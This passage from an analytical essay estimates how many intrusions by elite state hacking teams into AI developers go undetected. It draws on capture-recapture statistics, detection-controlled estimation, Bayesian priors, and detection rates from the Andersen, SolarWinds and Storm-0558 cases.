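where T is the number of searches, f₁ is the number of cases seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Mao discusses a real data set with 187 cases seen once, 56 seen twice and 28 seen three times. Two-group populations with 209, 234, 263 or 297 unseen cases all fit these data perfectly. Chao's formula gives about 208, just below the smallest of them.

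For the two searches that found 67 intrusions once and 33 twice, the formula gives an estimate of about 33 missed intrusions. Assuming that every intrusion was equally easy to find gives the same estimate. That assumption is the most optimistic one the data allow, although it may look neutral.

Lower limits like these could help a government judge whether intrusions by ordinary state teams are more common than reported, but they are much less useful for the top tier. If there is one known case and only one search found it, f₂ is zero and the formula is undefined. The analyst can then conclude only that there was at least one intrusion. The method also becomes unreliable if victims evict intruders after the first discovery, because few cases will be found twice, f₂ will be too small, and the supposed lower limit may exceed the true number.

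### Weaker assumptions about the lists

More recently, researchers have accepted that they can't avoid an assumption about the missing cases, and have looked for weaker ones. With three lists, there are seven observable combinations (on A only, on A and B, and so on) and an eighth, on none of the lists, that nobody can observe. The usual assumption is *no highest-order interaction*, which means that the association between lists A and B, measured by an odds ratio, is the same for cases on list C as for cases not on C. The analyst measures the association for cases on C and uses it to estimate how many cases are on none of the lists. No one can test the assumption from the lists alone, because a test would require knowing that number.

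Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, need the assumption to hold only for some of the lists, and only among cases that the remaining lists missed. With five lists, for example, two need to be independent only among cases that the other three missed and that share the same recorded characteristics. This may be reasonable if an agency and a security company exchange tips mainly about cases already on a third list. They also provide a sensitivity analysis showing how the estimate changes as the assumption fails by larger amounts, and apply the method to deaths in Peru's internal armed conflict.

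The 2026 work on Gaza extends this research to records with missing details, which would be very useful for incident reports. It still assumes no highest-order interaction, and it also assumes that details are missing at random, given what is on record. The second assumption would fail if an agency withheld an attacker's methods because they were unusually advanced.

Analysts using these methods need the characteristics of only the known cases, which is useful for studying intrusions because investigators can't judge the skill of an attacker they have never detected. But each kind of case must have a realistic chance of appearing on enough different combinations of lists to show how the lists are related. Analysts can learn nothing about that relationship from a single known OC5 intrusion on a single list.

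Analysts who can't defend the assumption that the lists are independent may still be able to defend limits on how strongly the lists depend on each other. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, turn such limits into a range for the population size. If analysts can't defend any limits, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against producing an estimate from the data. Models with different assumptions can fit the same lists equally well and give arbitrarily different answers. Their advice seems right for intrusions by the most skilled attackers, because the lists are short and the agencies that keep them share tips in secret.

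### Intruders who leave before anyone finds them

The timing of discoveries does not solve this problem either, because intruders who clean up and leave largely end the chance of discovery. Even a complete list of intrusions, recording whether each intruder was found or left first and when, would not show how soon defenders would have found the ones who left if they had stayed. This matters for AI developers because copying out terabytes of model weights may require a longer stay than an ordinary theft of documents.

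Medical statisticians know this as the problem of competing risks. A patient may be at risk of both heart disease and cancer but can die of only one, so the data don't show when the other would have killed them. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves that for any data on first events, some model with independent risks reproduces the data exactly. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the risks are independent. Infinitely many models with dependent risks fit equally well, and they can give very different estimates of what would have happened without one of the risks.

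In an example from Tsiatis, individuals who would experience one event early tend to experience the other late. If the two events are an intruder leaving and being discovered, the intruders who leave soonest tend to be the hardest to find, as one would expect of skilled teams. If nobody left, 37% of intruders would still be undiscovered after ten units of time. An analyst who assumed the two events were independent would calculate 14% from the same data, and would think the defenders much better at finding intruders than they are.

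Recorded characteristics of the intrusions can sometimes help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds for two common types of survival model when such characteristics are included. But the analyst would need them for every intrusion, including those where the intruders left before anyone noticed.

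## Models that make detection depend on attacker skill

Economists who study tax evasion have a similar problem. When an examiner finds nothing wrong with a tax return, the file doesn't show whether the taxpayer was honest or the examiner missed something. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) proposed modelling the offence and its detection together, with one equation for whether someone breaks the rules and another for whether an inspector notices. For intrusions, the second equation could make detection less likely as attackers become more skilled. Known intrusions by weaker attackers would then provide some information about how many by top-tier attackers went undetected, though how much depends on assumptions that the incident record can't test.

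### Tax returns and the people who audit them

The simplest version treats evasion and detection as yes-or-no events. Suppose that taxpayers of a certain kind evade with probability 0.6, and that an examiner notices evasion with probability 0.5. The examiner then finds something on 30% of these returns. The other 70% are a mixture of honest and undetected dishonest returns:

0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7.

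Each return contributes a term like the 0.3 to the likelihood if evasion was detected and a term like the 0.7 if it wasn't. The software searches for the coefficients in both equations that maximize the product of these terms. An ordinary regression would treat all returns without detected evasion as honest.

Data from a single examiner can't separate the two probabilities, but comparing examiners helps. If two examiners review returns from similar taxpayers, and one finds evasion on 60% of returns while the other finds it on 30%, the second must be half as likely to notice evasion as the first.

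Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied the idea to audits that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used to measure compliance. He had 2,267 returns for 1982 and 3,050 for 1985. Examiners had found understated income on about two-thirds of them, after weighting to match the population. Examiners often find only part of what a taxpayer has hidden, so his detection equation allows any fraction from none to all. An examiner who finds $1,000 may have caught all of a $1,000 evasion or half of a $2,000 one, and the likelihood adds up all such possibilities. The model assumes that examiners never find evasion that didn't happen.

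In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 of the returns, and Feinstein estimated a separate detection rate for each. The rates varied widely even after he allowed for the kinds of taxpayer each examiner had received. On average, examiners detected about half of the evasion. He therefore estimated total evasion by multiplying the detected amount by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985. He gave margins of ±0.42 and ±0.49, but called them 90% confidence intervals in one place and standard errors in another. If they are standard errors, the 90% interval for 1982 runs from about 1.25 to 2.63.

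Feinstein put evasion by individuals who filed returns at $47 billion for 1982, close to the IRS's estimate of $46.2 billion. The IRS had mostly relied on a 1976 study in which examiners audited returns a second time with records they did not normally have. The agreement between two quite different methods is better evidence for the multiplier than the fit of either model.

Other results were less reassuring. Most experts thought that false deductions were easier to catch than hidden income because deductions leave a paper trail, but estimated detection was slightly lower for deductions. When Feinstein instead assumed that examiners caught every false deduction, the 1985 multiplier rose to 2.77. When he let evasion and detection depend on shared unrecorded factors, he estimated a correlation of 0.8 between the two. Perhaps examiners looked harder when they noticed something suspicious about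 a taxpayer that was not in the data.

Feinstein warned that absolute detection rates are much harder to estimate than differences between examiners. In effect, the model's highest detection rates belong to the best examiners, and everyone else is measured against them. The best rate ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the version of the model. He suggested asking a few outstanding examiners to audit a set of reference cases, which would show how much evasion there was and help calibrate the rest. That would be harder for intrusions, because even the best investigators may miss most of what an OC5 team does.

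### An intrusion likelihood

A firm can suffer several intrusions in one year, so a count model suits intrusions better than a yes-or-no model. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, modelled counts of violations using more than a thousand Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections. He allowed for differences between inspectors and for violations that persisted from one inspection to the next, as an undiscovered intruder might. Cohen (2007), in *Gains, Claims and Pains*, a thesis on workplace safety, derives the count version, in which the number of detected violations is Poisson with mean r × d, as in the standard model for under-reported counts.

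For intrusions, each factor gets its own equation:

log r = a + b × (value of the target)

log(d / (1 − d)) = c − g × (attacker's skill) + h × (defender's monitoring).

The constant a differs by tier, so each tier has its own rate. The second equation is the skill-detection link with monitoring added. It uses the logarithm of the odds, d / (1 − d), so that d stays between 0 and 1. If g is positive, more skilled attackers are harder to detect.

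The likelihood for a firm-year with no known intrusion is e^(−r × d). If r is 0.10 and d is 0.05, this is 99.5%, made up of the 90.5% of firm-years in which nobody from the top tier breaks in and the 9.0% in which somebody does but no one finds out. These two cases look the same in the data. Because r and d again appear only as a product, the model can separate them only if the two equations contain different variables.

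### Something that changes detection but not intrusion

In Feinstein's tax study, the examiner affected whether the IRS found evasion but presumably not whether the taxpayer had evaded. Economists call this an exclusion condition, because the analyst excludes the examiner from the evasion equation. Without such a condition, the analyst may be unable to tell from the data whether violations are common but rarely caught or rare but often caught. In Cohen's example, the equations for violation and detection are both logistic and contain the same variable, so the analyst can swap them without changing the fit.

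An exclusion condition is still not enough to determine the true rate without an assumption about the shape of the link. Suppose three groups of firms have weak, medium and strong monitoring and face the same rate of top-tier intrusions. Over a very long period, their known intrusions average 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 per firm-year. If each improvement in monitoring multiplies the odds of detection by the same factor, as in the equation above, the only true rate that fits is 0.10, which gives detection probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and odds of 1/4, 1 and 4. But if each improvement adds the same amount to the probability of detection, any true rate of at least 0.08 fits equally well. A rate of 0.20, for example, gives detection probabilities of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4.

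Cohen found that the logistic form can separate the two factors if a variable that affects only detection takes at least three values. The linear form can't, and neither can the exponential form, in which each improvement multiplies the probability by a constant. This finding corrected Feinstein's statement that only the exponential fails among the usual forms.

The logistic form also assumes that enough monitoring would catch everyone. If half of all top-tier intrusions leave no trace in anything the firms record, the probability of detecting one cannot exceed 0.5, and the known rates in the example imply a true rate of 0.20 rather than 0.10. It's hard to rule this out for a team that has years to prepare.

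Log retention is a plausible candidate for a variable that affects only detection. Keeping logs longer would have helped investigators in many of the BRICKSTORM cases, but it doesn't keep an intruder out. Live alerts are a worse candidate, because a defender who sees one may stop the attackers before they get near the weights. Alerts would then reduce successful intrusions as well as reveal them.

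The logistic model can go wrong if attackers choose their targets partly by how well they are monitored. Suppose attackers prefer less watchful firms, so that the true intrusion rates in the three groups are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06 per firm-year, while detection is still 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The rates of known intrusions are then 0.02, 0.04 and 0.048 per firm-year. The model fits these figures perfectly with a true rate of 0.05 in every group, although the actual average is 0.08. It also estimates detection at 0.4, 0.8 and 0.96, which is far too high.

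The model can also overestimate the intrusion rate, because firms with more to steal may both attract more attackers and pay for better monitoring. If the true rates are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, the model estimates about 0.15, when the average is 0.12. An intelligence service that wants one particular developer's weights can't switch to a company with weaker monitoring, so avoidance is probably a smaller problem for the top tier than for criminals. Overestimation is likely to be worse, because the developers with the best models have the most reason to keep their logs.

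The forensic team is the closest equivalent to Feinstein's examiners. If teams are assigned to firms at random, a team's skill should affect what it finds but not whether there was an intrusion. But most firms call in investigators because they already suspect something, and they may hire the best ones for the worst cases. Cohen had a similar worry about inspections prompted by accidents or complaints, so he used only planned ones. A similar programme for intrusions would schedule searches of firms, including those with no sign of trouble, and assign the teams at random.

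Several teams could also search preserved copies of the same logs and disks, much as biologists visit a site repeatedly to look for a species. Turek, Wehrhahn and Gimenez (2020), in *Bayesian Non-Parametric Detection Heterogeneity in Ecological Models*, describe models that assume an occupied site stays occupied. If observers see the species at a site at least once, their visits without a sighting there show how often they miss it. The versions they recommend use the data to estimate how many groups of sites there are, where the groups differ in how easy the species is to detect. The same approach would measure how often forensic teams miss intruders that at least one team can find. However, it would provide almost no evidence about the size of a group of intruders that every team nearly always misses.

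The length of an investigation is easy to record but would make a poor exclusion variable. Cohen used case length as the variable that affected detection but not violation, and estimated that longer cases had higher detection rates. But an inspector who finds many violations presumably takes longer to close the case, and a forensic investigation likewise lasts longer if there is something to find.

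New detection tools may be more promising. A scanner that Google published in late 2025 raised the chance of finding attackers who had broken into a firm in 2024, but it could not have affected their choice of firm or whether they got in. This would help an analyst study their campaign, but the scanner looks for one family of malware and would not reveal an OC5 team that wrote new tools for its target. Comparing tools is at least easier than measuring absolute detection rates. *Testing efficacy with detection controlled estimation* (Bradford, Kleit and colleagues, 2001) used Feinstein's method to compare remote and in-person checks for high blood pressure, and found that the remote checks missed 7% fewer cases.

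Even a perfect exclusion condition is useful only with enough known cases. Feinstein's data had many, because examiners found evasion on most returns. The invented record of 200 firm-years contained only one known top-tier intrusion, too few to estimate how detection varies across three levels of monitoring. The analyst therefore has to estimate this from intrusions by criminals and ordinary state teams, and extend the result to the top tier.

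### Extending the link to the top tier

The invented example of 100 intrusions can test this extension. Suppose an analyst has somehow learned that investigators detect 80% of criminal intrusions and 40% of those by ordinary state teams. The record also contains one known top-tier intrusion. The true number is 20, because d₅ is really 0.05, but the analyst doesn't know this. If skill rises by the same amount from each tier to the next, three simple links give these predictions:

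| Assumed link | Effect of each step up in skill | Predicted d₅ | Top-tier intrusions implied by one known case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Halves the probability of detection | 0.2 | 5 |
| Logistic | Divides the odds of detection by 6 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Straight line | Subtracts 0.4 from the probability | 0 | No upper limit |

All three links fit the two lower tiers exactly, so those tiers can't be used to choose between them. Taken literally, the straight line's detection probability of zero for the top tier contradicts the known case, since nobody could have found that intrusion. If d₅ is slightly above zero, the number of intrusions could be almost any number. The logistic link predicts the highest detection probability for the top tier, but even under it half of the top-tier intrusions go undetected.

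The answer also depends on how the analyst measures skill. RAND's headcounts for OC3, OC4 and OC5 are 10, 100 and 1,000, which are equal steps on a logarithmic scale, as the table assumes. RAND's budgets are $1 million, $10 million and $1 billion, so the second step on that scale is twice as long as the first. If the analyst used budgets, the logistic link would divide the odds of detection by 36 instead of 6 at the second step. The predicted d₅ would fall to 0.018, and one known case would imply 55 intrusions instead of 10. Nobody designed either measure to show how well attackers hide, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one to the other.

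Small errors in the lower tiers' detection probabilities also cause large errors in the top-tier estimate. If the true detection probability for ordinary state teams were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the logistic link would predict a d₅ of 0.2 and imply 5 top-tier intrusions. If it were 0.3, the link would predict 0.044 and imply about 23. An analyst probably wouldn't know the probability for ordinary state teams to within ten percentage points.

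A more basic reason to distrust the extension is that part of the fall in detection from criminals to state teams reflects their different aims rather than their skill. OC4 and OC5 teams may both want to stay hidden, so detection could fall much less between them. If it didn't fall at all, one known case would imply 2.5 intrusions.

### Skill that investigators can judge only after detection

The detection equation requires a measure of the attacker's skill, but investigators judge skill from what they find. Suppose an analyst scores the attackers' skill in each known intrusion from 1 to 10, and raises the score if they stayed hidden for two years. A regression will then show that skilled attackers take longer to find, even if no other sign of skill is related to hiding, because the score already reflects how long they stayed hidden.

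A score based on tools alone would be less circular, but it would measure the skill attackers used in an intrusion rather than all the skill they have. The regression might correctly show that crude methods get caught, but the analyst couldn't apply that result to elite teams as a group without knowing how often they use crude methods.

Biologists have a partial solution. Worthington, McCrea and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of population size when capture probability depends on individual states*, model animals whose chance of capture depends on their state. A foraging animal, for example, may be easier to catch than a resting one. Researchers observe an animal's state only when they catch it, so the model accounts for the other periods by adding up the probabilities of every sequence of states the animal could have passed through. It calculates the chance that an animal was never caught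 in the same way. The researchers applied the model to great crested newts, using the pond where they caught each newt as its recorded state.

This works because researchers repeatedly catch and release many of the same animals. From the gaps between captures, they can estimate how often animals change state and how catchable they are in each state. A firm that finds an intruder tries to throw it out, so most intrusions provide only one capture. An analyst might instead follow a hacking group, since the same group can appear at many victims, sometimes with crude tools and sometimes with excellent ones. But the analyst would have to recognise the group when it uses excellent tools, which is when attribution is hardest. The method is better suited to ordinary state teams with dozens of known victims than to an OC5 operation against one AI developer.

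### Wages, fraud and the choice of a prior

The selection models associated with James Heckman, which analysts with some training in economics may think of first, cannot estimate how many intrusions are missing from a list. In the standard example, researchers see wages only for women who have jobs, and those women may differ in unrecorded ways from women who don't. A selection model has one equation for wages and another for whether a woman works, and lets the unrecorded influences on the two be correlated. The researchers know which women have no job, and they have those women's ages and education. The equivalent for intrusions would be a list of all intrusions, with details such as the amount stolen missing from some. A Heckman model could help estimate the average size of the thefts from such a list.

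A table of firms is closer to the problem Dale Poirier studied in 1980, in which the analyst sees only whether two yes-or-no events both happened. His model gives each firm two hidden scores, which may be correlated, and an event happens when its score is above zero. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou write in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (2014) that the model can separate the two events if the equation for each score leaves out a variable that appears in the other.

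The correlation between the scores could matter a lot for intrusions. In Feinstein's data, unrecorded factors seemed to raise both evasion and detection. For intrusions they may work in opposite directions, since a carelessly run firm is both easier to break into and less likely to notice. Suppose half the firms are careless, with a true intrusion rate r₅ of 0.16 and a detection probability d₅ of 0.02, while the other half have an r₅ of 0.04 and a d₅ of 0.17. The average true rate is 0.10, and known intrusions accumulate at 0.005 per firm-year. An analyst who divides 0.005 by the average detection probability across firms, 0.095, gets a rate of about 0.05, half the true one. The estimate is too low because most intrusions happen at the careless firms, which are less likely to detect them.

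Wang (2005), in *Securities Fraud*, adapted Poirier's approach to study corporate fraud and pointed out that the same characteristic of a company can affect fraud and its detection in opposite ways, so that neither effect shows up in the number of known frauds. Similarly, if a developer's new monitoring doubled the chance of detection while its stronger access controls halved the number of intrusions, the number of known intrusions would stay the same and the improvements would seem to have achieved nothing.

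Hahn and colleagues criticise Wang's later version of the model, published in 2013. In Poirier's model, an honest firm can have a high enough score to be "caught". Wang rules out false accusations but otherwise keeps the same equations, which they say "would seem to defy justification". They tested Wang's model on 2,000 simulated observations. When its assumptions were correct, it estimated each firm's chance of cheating more accurately than their own method did. When they replaced its straight-line relationships with wavy ones, its estimates were badly wrong. Their own method avoided the worst errors, but they had given it the correct detection probabilities. They note that with wrong ones it could have been far off in both tests.

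Hahn and colleagues propose a Bayesian alternative. The analyst estimates the probability of *detected* misconduct as flexibly as the data allow, then divides it by a detection probability drawn from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data. They applied this method to 25,889 firm-years at American companies from 2004 to 2010. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had cited companies for accounting misconduct in about 0.5% of these. They assumed that the commission caught 30% of offenders on average, and a larger share at companies that were often in the news or whose employees could earn rewards for reporting fraud. They also assumed an upper limit on how likely any single company was to cheat. Their estimates of misconduct were no higher than 15%, in line with a study of Arthur Andersen's former clients.

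They acknowledge that the assumed average detection rate and the upper limit play "dominant roles" in this result. Other assumptions changed which companies looked dishonest. In their first version, companies with a lot of cash seemed less likely to cheat and companies with high income seemed more likely. Both patterns reversed when they used the same data but assumed that cash makes misconduct easier to hide and that high income attracts the regulator's attention.

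A Bayesian model of the top tier would give an estimate even with a single known case. To see where the estimate would come from, suppose r₅ is either 0.01 or 0.10, d₅ is either 0.05 or 0.5, and the analyst considers all four combinations equally likely. After 200 firm-years, there is one known intrusion.

| r₅ | d₅ | Expected known intrusions | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
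| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 25% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 25% | 44.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 25% | 44.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 10 | 25% | Under 0.1% |

The record nearly rules out frequent intrusions that are easy to detect, but it can't distinguish rare intrusions, half of which become known, from frequent ones that almost never do. If these two explanations started out equally likely, each would have a probability of 50% after 100 known intrusions in 20,000 firm-years. An analyst who began by thinking the first nine times as likely as the second would still think so after any amount of such data.

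The real data can exclude only very low values of d₅. If 0.5% of firm-years contain a known top-tier intrusion, d₅ must be at least 0.005, because a lower value would produce too few known cases even if every firm-year contained a top-tier intrusion. Assuming that at most 40% of firm-years contain one, known or not, raises the minimum only to 0.0125. Above that minimum, the prior determines which values of d₅ are more likely. One advantage of Hahn and colleagues' method is that the analyst can fit the data once and then try many priors, so readers can see how much the estimate of r₅ changes under different assumptions about d₅.

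## Measuring detection from sources outside the incident record

A prior for d₅ has to rest on evidence other than the known intrusions it is meant to correct. The ideal evidence would be a count of the hidden events by a second method, which an analyst could use to check how many of them the usual method had caught. The study of Arthur Andersen's former clients, whose results were consistent with Hahn and colleagues' estimates of accounting misconduct, comes close to this for corporate fraud. The evidence for state intrusions is patchier, and there is less of it for more skilled attackers.

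### When one auditor's clients came under suspicion

Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of America's large public companies until the collapse of its client Enron in late 2001 put it out of business. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who, like regulators, the press and short sellers, had reason to examine the companies' accounts unusually carefully. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales treated this as an experiment in detection. According to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, they found that three times as much fraud was detected at former Andersen clients as at other companies.

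Their method needs only the definition of conditional probability. Analysts see a fraud only if a company commits it and somebody catches it, so

Pr(fraud and caught) = Pr(fraud) × Pr(caught, given fraud).

This is r × d under other names. Dyck and his colleagues wrote the equation once for former Andersen clients and once for everyone else, and divided one by the other. If both groups committed fraud equally often, Pr(fraud) cancels. If the extra scrutiny caught every fraud at the former clients, their detection probability is 1 and drops out as well. What remains is

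normal detection probability = (rate of caught fraud at other companies) / (rate of caught fraud at former Andersen clients).

Both rates on the right are observable. The study compared 353 former clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. It counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The extra scrutiny came later than the start of these frauds and took everyone by surprise, so no company could have held back in anticipation of it.

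The estimated detection probability depended on what counted as fraud. It was 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed, 0.34 for accounting restatements (excluding those due to clerical errors), 0.47 for frauds that led to shareholder lawsuits and 0.52 for those that led to action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The researchers preferred to pool the first two, because a new auditor is best placed to find that kind of misconduct. The pooled estimate was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

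The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies, despite Andersen's reputation. The researchers checked eight measures of fraud and suspicious accounting for 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients did no worse on any of them. They also repeated the comparison for the years after 2003, when the extra scrutiny had faded, and found no difference between the groups. This result also helps rule out the possibility that the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, since the former clients should then have had fewer frauds left to discover.

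The 0.33 figure is an upper bound on the normal detection probability because the scrutiny surely missed some frauds. If the new auditors and others examining former Andersen clients caught a share c of the frauds there, the true probability is 0.33 × c, or about 0.2 if c is 0.6. Enron also made people more suspicious of companies that had never hired Andersen, which raised the comparison group's detection rate above normal and pushed the estimate up further.

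For top-tier intrusions, the value of c would matter far more than the ratio. Suppose that ordinary monitoring finds a top-tier intruder at 2 firms in 1,000, and an exceptionally thorough search of similar firms finds one at 6 in 1,000. The ratio is again 0.33. If thorough searches find only 15% of OC5 teams (c = 0.15), d₅ is 0.05, but the analyst could not learn this from the two counts. Searching late is also harder for intrusions than for fraud, because the logs that recorded an intruder's arrival may be gone after 90 days, whereas an accounting entry from 2000 was still in the ledger in 2002.

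The Andersen study is useful as a benchmark and a study design, though it doesn't cover intrusions, let alone those by the most skilled attackers. Even where the law requires annual audits and the evidence stays on file, people seem to catch at most about a third of offenders.

### SolarWinds: three victims in about a hundred

When investigators uncover a spying campaign, they can sometimes list its victims, including those that had not noticed the intrusion. The share of victims that noticed it on their own is a direct estimate of the chance that a victim detects the attackers behind that campaign.

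SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates to its main product, Orion. The code gave them a possible way into every network that installed the updates. The US government later identified the attackers as the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by Congress's audit agency.

The number of victims depends on the definition. Nearly 18,000 customers received the infected software, but the SEC's *Complaint* (2023) against SolarWinds puts the number that the attackers went on to exploit at about 100. Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, reported a White House count of at least nine agencies and about 100 companies. SolarWinds estimated fewer than 100 in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* and noted that some of the 18,000 downloads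 could never have been affected. The lower figures fit the definition of a successful intrusion used so far, which requires access that brings the attacker materially closer to its goal.

If the SEC's allegations are right, three of these victims noticed something wrong on their own. A government agency told SolarWinds in June 2020 that its Orion software was trying to contact unknown websites. A cybersecurity firm reported malicious activity in October. In December a second firm, evidently FireEye, found the hidden code and sent it to SolarWinds. FireEye had detected an intrusion into its own systems in November, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. Several federal agencies learned of their breaches only when Microsoft told them.

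Three in a hundred, or 3%, may be lower than the true share, because other victims may have noticed something without telling SolarWinds. The list of victims may also be too short. The GAO found that agencies had kept uneven amounts of the data investigators needed. More than a year after the discovery, the chairwoman of the House Oversight Committee was alarmed to hear that the attackers might still have access that nobody had found (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2022). Any victims still missing from the list had by definition not noticed, so adding them would lower the share.

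SolarWinds itself took longer to detect the attackers than its customers did. The SEC alleged that the attackers got in by January 2019 and moved around the company's network for nearly two years, taking about seven million emails from more than 70 employees, some of whom worked in security. In November 2019 they put harmless test code into Orion to see whether anyone would notice. Nobody did, and three months later they began inserting malicious code. An AI developer guarding its weights is in roughly the same position as SolarWinds, because its network holds what the attackers need.

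The case also corrects an assumption in the earlier calculation about campaigns with many victims, that a single discovery exposes everyone. The first two discoveries exposed nobody else. According to the SEC, SolarWinds failed to find the cause of the agency's problem, and when the first cybersecurity firm asked whether other customers had seen anything similar, an employee falsely said no. If each of n victims has a chance p of noticing, and each discovery has a chance q of exposing the campaign, the campaign comes to light with probability

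1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ.

If each of 100 victims has an independent 3% chance (p = 0.03) of discovering the operation, the chance that it is exposed is 95% if every discovery leads to exposure, but 63% if only one in three does. For an operation with a single victim, the chances are 3% and 1%.

Exposure also cut short the time victims had to detect the intrusion themselves. The attackers had been sending out malicious code for about ten months when FireEye found it, which prompted everyone else to look. If the remaining victims had not been alerted and had kept noticing at the same rate, about 14% would have noticed within four years. The 3% therefore applies to a period of months, and a firm has a better chance of detecting an intruder who stays longer, provided the intruder doesn't become harder to find with time.

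The aftermath could serve as an Andersen-style experiment. Orion customers searched their networks in early 2021 because they had bought that monitoring software, a choice that presumably had little to do with whether another state had also broken in. Researchers could count the unrelated state intruders that these searches found and compare them with the number found over the same months at similar organisations using a rival product. They would need confidential records from the companies that did the searching. The result would again be an upper bound on the detection rate, this time for state intruders rather than accounting fraud.

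### Exchange Online: one organisation in twenty-two

The second case has a better official account. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, read email in Microsoft's cloud service. The group had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft used to sign access tokens, the digital credentials that let users into their mailboxes. With the key and a flaw in Microsoft's software, it could forge tokens for essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, counted 22 victim organisations and 503 related personal accounts.

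The State Department found the intrusion through an alert its security staff had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert used a log of every access to State Department mailboxes, which was included in a premium licence the department had paid for. The alert had raised false alarms before, and what it flagged this time could have been mistaken for normal activity. The staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day, 16 June.

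The Board names no other organisation that noticed the intrusion on its own, and it found that only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. Few if any of the others had bought the extra logs. Microsoft notified the Commerce Department on 23 June and at first dated the data theft to 21 June, but later logs showed that the attackers had been in since 6 June. The British victims lacked the logs too, so the NCSC had trouble checking what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Even the State Department, which was watching closely by then, learned of one of its thirteen compromised accounts only after the authorities seized a server the attackers had rented.

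One in 22 is 4.5%, close to the SolarWinds figure. As with SolarWinds, the first discovery shortened the time everyone else had to detect the intrusion themselves. Commerce, for example, had only 17 days between the first access and Microsoft's call.

Microsoft believes Storm-0558 deliberately limited the number of its victims, weighing what it wanted to learn against the risk of detection. It also believes an earlier disruption had forced the group to use cruder servers than normal, which were easier to identify once someone had reported the intrusion. Both are reasons to be cautious about applying the figure to a team that has only one target and can use its preferred servers.

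Noticing an intrusion is only the first of the four steps that make up d. The Board mentions Operation Aurora, an earlier campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies, which investigators connect to the same group. Google was the only victim to publicly confirm the intrusion and blame China. Some of the others may have known as much as Google did, but an analyst relying on the companies' own public statements would have recorded only one case.

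### Why exposed campaigns make detection look better than it is

Both campaigns are in the public record because a victim noticed. This source therefore omits campaigns that no victim noticed, just as the incident lists it is supposed to correct omit undetected intrusions. To see the effect on the estimate, suppose there are 1,000 campaigns with 22 victims each, every victim has the same chance of noticing, and one discovery is enough to expose a campaign.

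| True chance that a victim notices | Campaigns exposed, out of 1,000 | Share of victims that noticed, in exposed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22 | 4.6% |
| 1% | 198 | 5.0% |
| 5% | 676 | 7.4% |

The Exchange Online figure of one in 22 is the lowest possible for an exposed campaign of this size, because at least one victim must have noticed. It therefore fits a true chance of one in a thousand that a victim notices at least as well as it fits one in twenty. It is evidence against high values, because if the true chance were 20%, exactly one victim would have noticed in only about 4% of exposed campaigns of this size. That calculation ignores how little time the other 21 victims had to notice.

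SolarWinds is slightly more informative because more than one victim discovered it. Excluding FireEye, whose discovery put the campaign on the list, two of the other 99 or so victims noticed, or about 2%. Another campaign that hit a hundred organisations undetected would lower the average to 1%, but it could not be included because no one would know about it.

The chance of noticing an intrusion also varied a great deal between victims. Two of the three organisations that caught the SolarWinds attackers were cybersecurity firms, and the State Department had spent three years refining its alerts. Averages of 3% or 4.5% probably combine many victims that had almost no chance of noticing with a few that had a good one. AI developers should be closer to the second group, so an average taken over ministries, think tanks and universities may understate their chances. A patient service with a choice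 of victims could avoid the few that are likely to notice. Storm-0558, for example, might have gone undetected for much longer if it had left the State Department alone. But a service that wants one developer's weights has to target that developer even if it is likely to notice.

Detection per victim also differs from detection per campaign. Once the two campaigns came to light, nearly all their known victims entered the record together, whether or not they had noticed anything. For these victims, d is therefore close to the chance that the *campaign* gets exposed. An analyst who applied d from the well-known campaigns to a single-target operation could overestimate it by a factor of twenty or more, judging by the SolarWinds figures of 63% and 1%.

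### What leaked files reveal

Intelligence services know how many operations they run, and their files occasionally leak. The Japan Times' *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013), which carried a Washington Post report, reported 231 offensive cyber-operations by US intelligence services in 2011. The figure came from a classified intelligence budget that Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, gave to the Post. It therefore covers US intelligence services generally, although people often attribute it to the NSA alone.

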